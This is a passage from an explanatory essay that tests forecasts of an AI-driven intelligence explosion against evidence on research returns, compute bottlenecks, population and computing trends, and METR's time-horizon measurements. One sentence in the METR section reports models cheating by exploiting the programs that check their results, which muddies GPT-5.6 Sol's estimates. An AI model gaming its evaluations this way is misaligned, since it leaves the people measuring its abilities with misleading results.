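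Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. In a later 2025 study, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. The evidence comes from a period when people did the research and had more computing power every year, so it's hard to separate the effect of extra researchers from that of extra chips. The value of r was also measured over a few past doublings and may not stay the same for the next ten.

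### Is computing power a bottleneck?

AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Thorstad borrows a general point about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous while the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast.

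Economists describe how well one resource can replace another with a formula such as

speed of progress = (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/ᵖ)

where L is the amount of research labour and C the amount of computing power, both starting at 1. The exponent here measures how easily labour replaces computing power, and is a different number from the p in the growth equation. When it is negative, progress needs both resources. With computing power fixed and unlimited labour, the first term disappears and progress reaches a maximum speed. An exponent of −1 gives a maximum of twice the original speed, −0.5 gives four times, and −0.2 gives 32 times. Small changes in a number that nobody has measured well can therefore decide whether there is an explosion.

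In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, labour could largely replace computing power. Their second model accounted for experiments on the largest AI systems needing more computing power as those systems grow, and in that model both labour and computing power were essential. The data covered only four companies, and neither model is clearly right.

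Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around the shortage. They could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, or improve the software so that each one uses less computing power. They might also improve existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, which takes months. Anthropic's agents already work this way to some extent, since they tested their training methods on a small model for half an hour at a time.

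A method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, which weakens this reply. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found later in 2025 that most of the gains in training efficiency over the previous decade or so came from changes whose benefits grew with model size, so small experiments could have missed much of their value. If future improvements are similar, researchers will need large experiments to find them, and a shortage of computing power will hold them back much sooner.

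Neither side expects the supply of chips to stay fixed. A shortage would slow progress until companies made more chips, and better AI systems might help design them. But chip factories take years to build, so even if each improvement kept helping to produce the next, construction would limit the pace for a while.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic has published self-reported figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, the company said that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Google's chief executive said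 in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

The speedup implied by such figures is easy to overestimate. Suppose writing code takes up 30 percent of a researcher's time, and AI removes four-fifths of that work. The researcher saves 24 percent of her time and works about 1.3 times as fast. If AI did 26 percent of all research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. So it is not surprising that Anthropic's 2026 system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, even though AI was writing most of the company's code.

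People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. The tools made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards the programmers believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Current tools are far better than those of early 2025, so the trial does not show how much AI helps now, but it gives reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers to estimate their own gains.

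Progress has not doubled in speed, but this is only weak evidence that it never will. If the work humans still do limits the speed of progress, raising AI's share of the work from 26 to 50 percent increases that speed from about 1.35 to 2 times the original, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent increases the speed from 10 to 100 times the original. Progress could therefore look almost normal until AI systems were doing nearly all the work, then accelerate sharply.

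But the last few percent may also be the hardest to automate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled all the engineering, but the experts still rejected their papers because the agents gave up on good ideas too early. If choosing and judging ideas was only a tenth of the original work, and AI could not speed it up, research could become at most ten times as fast, however quickly machines did the rest.

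## Can a rising trend be extended to a singularity?

Many forecasts of a singularity take something that has risen for decades, such as the speed of computers, and extend the curve, rather than trying to work out how quickly machines could improve themselves. Because the data stop at the present, the forecaster needs a reason to believe that the trend will continue, even though extending real data can seem safer than theorizing about machines that don't exist yet.

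### What an extrapolation assumes

Suppose someone argues that computing power has doubled every two years for half a century, so machines will be far more intelligent than people within a few decades. Besides the data, the argument needs three premises:

1. Whatever caused the trend will continue to cause it.
2. The trend is not close to a ceiling.
3. The measured quantity rises together with the one in the conclusion.

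Passenger aircraft show how a trend can end when its cause does. Airliners cruised at about 300 kilometres per hour in the 1930s and about 900 by 1960, and Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,000 from 1976. Airliners now cruise at about 900 again. Faster flight was physically possible, but it used too much fuel, and people on the ground objected to sonic booms.

Growth slows as it nears a ceiling. A newborn, for example, doubles its weight in about five months, but if it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh about 14 tonnes on its fifth birthday.

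The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Walsh accepts that the number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling, and that the number of calculations per unit of energy has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. He responds with the "fast-thinking dog" argument, adapted from Vinge. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Someone could measure the dog's thinking speed perfectly and extend the trend correctly, and still learn nothing about when it would be able to play.

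A chess program, on the other hand, does play better on a faster computer, because it can look further ahead. Unlike the dog, it already has a method for turning extra time into better moves. Walsh agrees that faster computers have helped AI by letting it learn from more data in less time. Speed can therefore be a good guide to ability for a particular kind of system over a particular range of speeds. Anyone who forecasts a singularity from rising speed has to show that this relationship holds all the way to that point.

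### Why an exponential curve gives no date

Even if all three premises are true, an exponential trend never reaches a mathematical singularity. Walsh contrasts 2ᵗ, which equals 2 when t is 1, with the hyperbolic function 1/(1 − t), which has no finite value when t is 1. The hyperbolic function equals 10 when t is 0.9, 100 when t is 0.99 and 1,000 when t is 0.999.

Some curves that grow faster than exponentially never become infinite either. For example, 2 to the power 2ᵗ equals 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 as t goes from 0 to 4. It soon passes any number a person could write out in full, but it is finite at every date.

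Getting a date from an exponential curve requires choosing a threshold. There may be good reasons to choose one threshold over another, but they have to come from something other than the curve. Kurzweil's date is 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was in 2005. If that amount doubled every year, a threshold of a thousand times would be reached about 20 years earlier.

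An exponential curve has no "knee", the point Kurzweil also describes where slow growth appears to become explosive. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, a chart of the first ten years seems nearly flat until about year 7, when the curve reaches an eighth of the chart's height and turns sharply upwards. On a chart of the first 20 years, year 7 lies along the bottom edge and the bend appears at about year 17. Cutting the ten-year chart off at a height of 128 moves the bend to year 4. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is a straight line.

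People living through exponential growth may still notice a sudden change, for instance when machines become good enough to replace them at work. But that change depends on the level of human ability, so no one could find it by looking only at the shape of the curve.

### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast based on a curve that does reach infinity is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in the journal Science in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and cybernetician at the University of Illinois, wrote it with his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. In that case, they wrote, their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

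They knew that animal populations usually level off. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the more flies there are, the more slowly their numbers grow. People can communicate, though, and von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a large population might cooperate so well against nature that its growth rate would rise with its size. They wrote this as

dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people and a and k are constants. This is the equation for returns to self-improvement with people in place of machines and an exponent above 1, so the population becomes infinite at a finite date. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found the curve that came closest to them:

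N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years, and 2026.87 is the middle of November 2026. The value of k was 0.99, which makes the exponent in the growth equation almost exactly 2. Doubling the population therefore doubles its percentage growth rate, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. With a century left, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and so on.

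The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by only about 7 percent. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Anyone can now compare the formula with what happened. The actual figures below are United Nations estimates and projections from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

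| Middle of the year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion | 72% | 0.8% |

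The forecast did well for over 30 years. In 1987 Umpleby, who followed the prediction for decades, published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who writes that the formula consistently outperformed conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The experts who called the paper "ridiculous" in letters to Science were right that the population would not become infinite, but for a generation they would have made better predictions with its formula.

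The actual population fell below the curve between mid-1993 and mid-1994. Its growth rate had peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, when the formula gave 1.6 percent, and dropped below the formula's rate in 1974. By then, the population was about 12 percent above the curve, so it took another 20 years to fall below it. Someone who watched only the total would have thought the forecast was still on track long after its central assumption had failed.

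The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. Von Foerster and his colleagues had given a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the missed date alone would not refute the formula. But even if doomsday were at the late end of that range and the rest of the formula stayed the same, there should have been about 31 billion people by the middle of 2026.

### Why the population left the curve

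A larger population stopped leading to faster population growth. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains that the population boomed because fewer children died, not because parents had more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Education, contraception and the move to cities lowered birth rates further. People kept inventing things, but this no longer made the population grow faster. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in the same article that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

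Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity and was using the equation to attract attention. The date he chose was his birthday. The paper recommended cutting the birth rate by about half, and according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The paper's inference from a good fit to an infinite population failed, but its warning was consistent with what followed. Spears, though, thinks birth rates would have fallen without any campaign to lower them.

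The fit was also less secure than it looked. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that the population at first grew exponentially, at about 0.03 percent a year. Growth then gradually sped up and followed a hyperbola only from about 1700. Extending that hyperbola puts the singularity in 2030. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the curve, suggests that a doomsday around 2100 also gives a reasonable fit if k is 1.17. The margin of five and a half years describes how precisely one formula fits the data and does not account for the possibility that another formula is correct.

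Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation, but that percentage depends on where the calendar starts. In terms of population, they were extrapolating from fewer than 3 billion people to infinity. The formula also fails when extended backward, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

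In *1960*, a blog post he labelled very speculative, Alexander (2019) connects the failure of this forecast to AI. He argues that the feedback between population and invention that Kremer modelled weakened when population growth slowed, and that AI might restore it by letting people turn money into researchers. This is a possible new cause of hyperbolic growth, but the old data cannot show how strong it would be, because they come from a period when every researcher had to be born and educated.

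### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Many trends do have a ceiling, and the difficulty is to see it in advance. Logistic growth follows the equation

dL/dt = r·L·(1 − L/C)

where L is the quantity, C the ceiling and r the growth rate when L is very small. While L is far below C, the term in brackets is close to 1, and the growth is almost exponential. When L reaches half of C, the growth rate has fallen to half of r, and this is the inflection point, after which the curve becomes less steep.

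The table compares an exponential curve with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 100. Both start at 1, and r is set so that the exponential doubles every year.

| Logistic curve as a share of its ceiling | Years from the start | Logistic | Exponential | How far the exponential is ahead | Growth rate of the logistic, as a share of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 99% |
| 5% | 2.4 | 5 | 5.2 | 4% | 95% |
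| 20% | 4.6 | 20 | 24.8 | 24% | 80% |
| 50% | 6.6 | 50 | 99 | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 9.8 | 90 | 891 | 890% | 10% |

At 5 percent of the ceiling, the curves differ by less than the error in most historical data. The 24 percent gap at the next stage assumes that the observer already knows r. In practice, an observer would choose the exponential that fits best, and one with slightly slower growth stays within 4 percent of the logistic curve up to 20 percent of the ceiling. By half the ceiling, even the best-fitting exponential differs from the logistic curve by about 13 percent at some point, and a careful observer would probably see that growth had slowed.

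The same problem makes it hard to estimate a ceiling. After 2.4 years, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches 5.0, one with a ceiling of 200 reaches 5.1, and the exponential, which has no ceiling, reaches 5.2. A 2 percent error in one measurement could double the estimated ceiling.

A good exponential fit is not evidence that a ceiling is either near or far away. Sceptics who say that every exponential eventually flattens may well be right and still have no idea whether machines will be slightly better than people when it happens, or a million times better. Finding the ceiling usually requires studying whatever would cause it, such as the size of atoms or the supply of electricity. Without such a study, the growth rate is a better early sign of a ceiling than the total, as it was for world population.

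### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil has an answer to the objection that exponential trends flatten. His law of accelerating returns, which he set out in an essay in 2001, runs roughly like this:

1. People use the products of each stage of technology to create the next, so technological progress speeds itself up.
2. Any particular technology follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits.
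3. As it approaches them, people put more effort into finding a replacement.
4. The replacement starts a new S-curve with a higher ceiling.
5. So progress as a whole continues exponentially, although no single technology does.

His main evidence is the amount of computation that a given sum of money buys. During the twentieth century, engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. By his figures, this amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He therefore thinks the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. Even growth of this kind, such as 2 to the power 2ᵗ, is finite at every date.

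The history of processors since his essay supports part of his account. The fastest personal computer chips ran at about 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004. Twenty years later, the figure was only about 6 billion, because faster chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers instead put more processors on each chip, and the total number of calculations kept rising, so a new S-curve had taken over from the one that flattened. But extra processors speed up only work that a computer can divide into parts and do at the same time, so total calculations became a poorer guide to how quickly a computer could finish some other tasks.

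The argument's weak point is the inference from its fourth step to its fifth. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. If one arrives every ten years, progress is exponential, with a tenfold gain per decade. If the wait instead doubles each time, from 10 years to 20 to 40, the gain is a thousandfold after 70 years, but the next tenfold gain takes another 80. A series of S-curves can produce almost any overall shape, depending on how high the ceilings are and how quickly replacements arrive. Kurzweil shows that new computing technologies arrived in time to replace old ones during one century, but not that they had to. In aviation, for example, Concorde had no successful replacement.

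### Modis and the choice of milestones

Kurzweil also applies his law to the whole history of the universe. He lists major events, such as the first cells, the first mammals, the invention of writing and the personal computer, and plots the time between events against how long ago they happened. The intervals get shorter, and on logarithmic axes the events lie close to a straight line heading towards the present.

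Critics objected that Kurzweil had chosen events to suit his theory. He replied by compiling lists from 15 sources, including encyclopedias and a museum, and found much the same pattern. This answers the objection, but all the lists could share a bias, because people remember more about the recent past and find more of it important. A historian might name one great event from a billion years ago, one from a million years ago, one from a thousand and one from ten. Each interval would then be roughly as long as the time from the earlier event to the present, and that is enough to produce the straight line.

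Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that the chart would have given the same result at any time in history. It measures time backwards from the day someone draws it, so the line always points to that day. Someone in 1500 who remembered past events in the same way would have concluded that the singularity was due in about 1500.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis supplied one of Kurzweil's lists but became one of his strongest critics. In 2002 he combined 13 sets of milestones and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them. He preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change had peaked and would fall. Modis later argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential, and that nothing guaranteed that another S-curve would follow it. In 2021 he argued that if the exponential were right, the previous 20 years should have produced about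 five events as important as the transistor or the discovery of the structure of DNA, but he could find none.

Modis's method has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, in that the result depends on which events are counted as milestones. Someone else might include gene editing or large language models, and historians may need decades to judge whether they belong. His logistic curve also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, but a list that includes human inventions is a questionable basis for that conclusion. His criticism that the data fit more than one curve is more convincing than his own forecast.

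Counting more events does not settle the question either. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology, divided the number in each period by the world's population, and concluded that innovation per person had peaked in 1873. But he gave every innovation equal weight, and the total number can keep rising while the number per person falls. Kurzweil found acceleration, Modis found a peak in the present, and Huebner found one in the nineteenth century. These results depend so much on what was counted that milestones are poor evidence for any of them.

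### Nordhaus's tests

Income per person is a measure that nobody designed for this debate. In the United States, it kept growing at about 2 percent a year during the twentieth century, as it had since the late nineteenth, even though computers became enormously cheaper. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in revised form in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked what else people should see if rapid progress in computing were about to make the whole economy grow faster.

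One way economic growth could accelerate is if people spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. Suppose productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information technology and by 1 percent everywhere else. Average productivity growth is 1.9 percent if information technology accounts for a tenth of spending, and 5.5 percent if it accounts for half. But when the prices of these goods fall, people often buy only a little more of them and spend the savings on something else, such as healthcare or restaurant meals. Sectors with slower productivity growth then make up more of the economy.

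The other route is through production. If machines can easily replace workers, businesses won't run short of labour as they invest part of their output in more machines, which then produce more output to invest. Growth then speeds up, and the share of income going to owners of machines and other capital approaches 100 percent. If machines still need people to work with them, the shortage of people limits growth.

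| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Fast-improving goods take a growing share of spending | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| The amount of capital rises faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Wage growth speeds up, because each worker has more machines | No |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Yes, slowly |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, slowly |

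He concluded that the singularity was not near. Even for the two signs that pointed towards one, he estimated that present trends would take about a century or longer to produce it. That estimate is also an extrapolation, so it depends on the same premises as the forecasts he was testing. Capital's share of income can also rise for reasons unrelated to machines, such as higher property prices or less competition between companies.

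The tests are better at detecting a gradual approach than a sudden one, since bottlenecks could keep growth at ordinary rates until machines can do nearly everything. Wages are also an uncertain sign, because they should rise while machines make workers more productive but could fall once machines can do the same jobs more cheaply.

Nordhaus's data also end before companies began to use large language models widely. US output per hour rose between 2 and 3 percent in 2024, faster than its average in the 2010s. But its growth has averaged about 2 percent a year since 1947 and has often been this fast. To pass Nordhaus's test, productivity growth would have to keep rising, which one year of data cannot show.

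## What do past forecasts and present AI trends show?

One way to judge forecasts based on trends is to test the method on past data. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist François Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels, transistors and DNA sequencing. They made thousands of forecasts from past dates, each time using only the previous five years of costs and extending the average yearly change for up to 20 years. They then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

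They assumed that each year's change was the technology's average change plus a random disturbance. The expected squared error of a forecast, measured in logarithms, is then

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly disturbance, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term grows because disturbances add up. The second grows faster because a forecaster who misjudges the yearly change repeats the mistake every year. The table shows the typical error when K is 10 percent.

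| Years ahead | If the forecaster knows the true trend | If the forecaster estimates it from five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 1.11 | A factor of 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 1.56 | 2.72 |

Suppose a product gets 10 percent cheaper every year. The forecast for 20 years ahead is about an eighth of today's price, but the actual price could easily be a third or a twentieth. Actual errors were larger than the formula implies, because a disturbance in one year tends to carry over into the next. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, they could predict the size of forecast errors fairly well.

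Extending a trend is therefore a reasonable way to forecast, and people can estimate its error. But the test covered only the costs of technologies that were clearly improving.

### Forecasts with dates

In 1993 Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but by 2023 they did not. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not ended yet, though a forecast that spans 25 years is easier to get right than a narrower one.

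In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made many specific predictions about life in 2009 and 2019. He later graded his own predictions for 2009 and found 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge about a hundred of the predictions for 2019, and they rated more than half of them plainly false. For instance, Kurzweil had expected people to routinely use displays in their glasses and contact lenses, and $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second, many times more than any device at that price could do in 2019. His prediction that a machine will pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029 remains open.

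The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, in which an intelligence explosion takes place in 2027. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and co-author Eli Lifland graded its claims about 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, though most of its other claims were on schedule. Kokotajlo had by then moved his own estimate to around 2030. In November 2026 he revised it again, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting the explosion "in 2027 after all".

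Other forecasters have been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the probability at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

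Even people who follow AI trends closely have underestimated them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes her forecast for the longest software tasks that an AI system would complete half the time by the end of 2026. Her median was tasks that take a human 24 hours, and she put the chance of a figure below about 15 hours at 20 percent. When she made the forecast, the best system managed about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, managed about 12.

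*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar forecasting error for questions that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models would pass the seven-minute mark, measured by how long the questions take people, by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. They could not be more precise because the model solved so much of their test.

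Forecasters have thus missed in both directions, and neither believers nor sceptics can settle the matter by pointing to the other side's failures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra's forecast used METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a METR paper in March 2025. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up in 2024. The measurement has four steps:

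1. Skilled professionals attempt a task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. An AI system attempts the same task, usually six times, and a program checks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success on tasks of each length, and finds the length at which the chance is 50 percent.
4. METR plots the logarithm of this length against the system's release date and fits a straight line through the leading systems. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

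The curve in step 3 has a simple form. If h is the time horizon and t the length of a task, then

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 1 and the horizon is one hour. On a 15-minute task, the odds are 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. On a four-hour task, they are 1 to 4, or 20 percent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a system works alone. Systems usually finish several times faster. Nor does the horizon mean that a system can do half of everything a person does in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an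 experienced employee might need much less time.

A model's success at a task also depends on more than how long the task takes people. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the first set of tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

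METR (2026) published new estimates in January, after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table adds two later models. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore slightly too high.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
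| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. The last column of the next table extends each line for two years from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, counting a working week as 40 hours.

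| First year used | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 160 hours, or four weeks |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 570 hours, or 14 weeks |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3,500 hours, or nearly two years |

All three lines describe the same history, yet within two years the longest forecast is more than 20 times the shortest. A forecaster who starts the line in 2024 assumes that the recent speed-up will last, while one who starts it in 2019 treats the speed-up partly as a temporary burst. The data contain only one such change of pace, so they cannot show which forecaster is right.

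METR's estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, its estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made growth since 2023 look faster.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the system fails as well as tasks it solves. By early 2026, few of its tasks were too hard for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95 percent range of 2.8 to 12.2 hours.

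Suppose an estimate depended on six long tasks and the system solved three, making its odds of success 1 to 1. Solving one more would raise the odds to 2 to 1 and, with β equal to 1, double its estimated horizon. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Cheating makes these measurements even less certain, because a model may pass a task by exploiting the program that checks the result, and someone has to decide how to count that attempt. In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. At seven months per doubling, that gap equals more than two and a half years of progress, so a forecaster could use the same model as evidence of a slowdown or of explosive growth.

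### An S-curve through the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a levelling-off fits METR's data equally well. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. METR had also tried a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

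Ge and colleagues' curve typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, while METR's exponential missed by about 18. But they chose their curve to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Suppose a curve gives 3 minutes for a model measured at 6, and 150 minutes for one measured at 170. The errors are 3 and 20 minutes. When they are squared, the second counts 44 times as much as the first, even though it is only 12 percent of the measured value and the first is 50 percent. With logarithms, the first error counts about 30 times as much as the second.

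A fit in units of time therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, because any curve that stays near zero until 2024 misses the early models by only minutes. The last few models also have the most uncertain measurements. A logistic curve that rises as steeply as this one did during 2025 would give GPT-4 a horizon of less than ten seconds in March 2023, but METR measured more than five minutes on its old tasks.

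The argument is about whether growth has been exponential since 2019, and a curve that is wrong by a factor of 30 or more for GPT-4 describes that history poorly. Fitting to logarithms is also a choice, though, and someone who wanted to predict next month's horizon to the nearest hour might reasonably prefer the other method.

### Two S-curves multiplied

Ge and colleagues' second model gives a reason for expecting a slowdown. They separate a language model's basic ability from its ability to reason, which companies began to train directly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The time horizon is then

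h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

where b is basic ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves, and r counts as zero for models without this training. In the fitted model, basic ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026.

Because the two are multiplied, one technology can keep the product rising while the other flattens. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with any number of equally steep S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. At first all the curves grow exponentially, and their product grows at the sum of their rates. Each time a curve levels off, the product's growth rate falls by the same amount, until the last curve flattens and the product stops growing. This is like Kurzweil's series of S-curves, except that the series ends unless someone invents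 another technology.

In the simplified case, growth is fastest at the beginning. METR instead found faster growth later, with a shorter doubling time after 2024 than before. The full model can produce a speed-up because reasoning switches on only in 2024, but the theorem alone does not explain the data.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their analysis. They tested the models on the same data used to fit them, and their second model has more adjustable constants than METR's line, which makes a close fit easier. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They aimed to show that forecasts of it are fragile.

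### What later models did to the ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which this curve reaches on 6 June 2025. On METR's old tasks, o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released about five weeks after it, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes on that date, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

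Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and reached 289 minutes on the same older tasks. That was above the ceiling, but its 95 percent range began below it, at 110 minutes, so the measurement alone was not conclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, or 3.6 times the ceiling.

METR measured Opus 4.6 with the new tasks, which had raised its estimates for other recent models by 7 to 55 percent. Even if the ceiling is raised by the full 55 percent, to 310 minutes, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice as high, and the estimate for Mythos Preview is more than three times as high.

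The second model's projections were also too low. They stayed close to METR's long-run trend until about July 2026. At seven months per doubling, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes would grow to only about 6.4 hours by then, but Opus 4.6 had reached nearly twice that by February. In this model, reasoning could at most double the total after passing its inflection point, not counting any further rise in basic ability.

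These measurements refute a ceiling near 200 minutes, but they don't rule out an S-curve that levels off at 100 or 10,000 hours, since logistic and exponential curves look alike far below the ceiling. Refitting the curve today could give a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. METR does not rely on logistic fits because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues' question about the cause of the growth also remains open. If reasoning was responsible for much of the growth since 2024, future growth depends on how much more reasoning can contribute and whether anything replaces it.

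### Is every doubling the same size?

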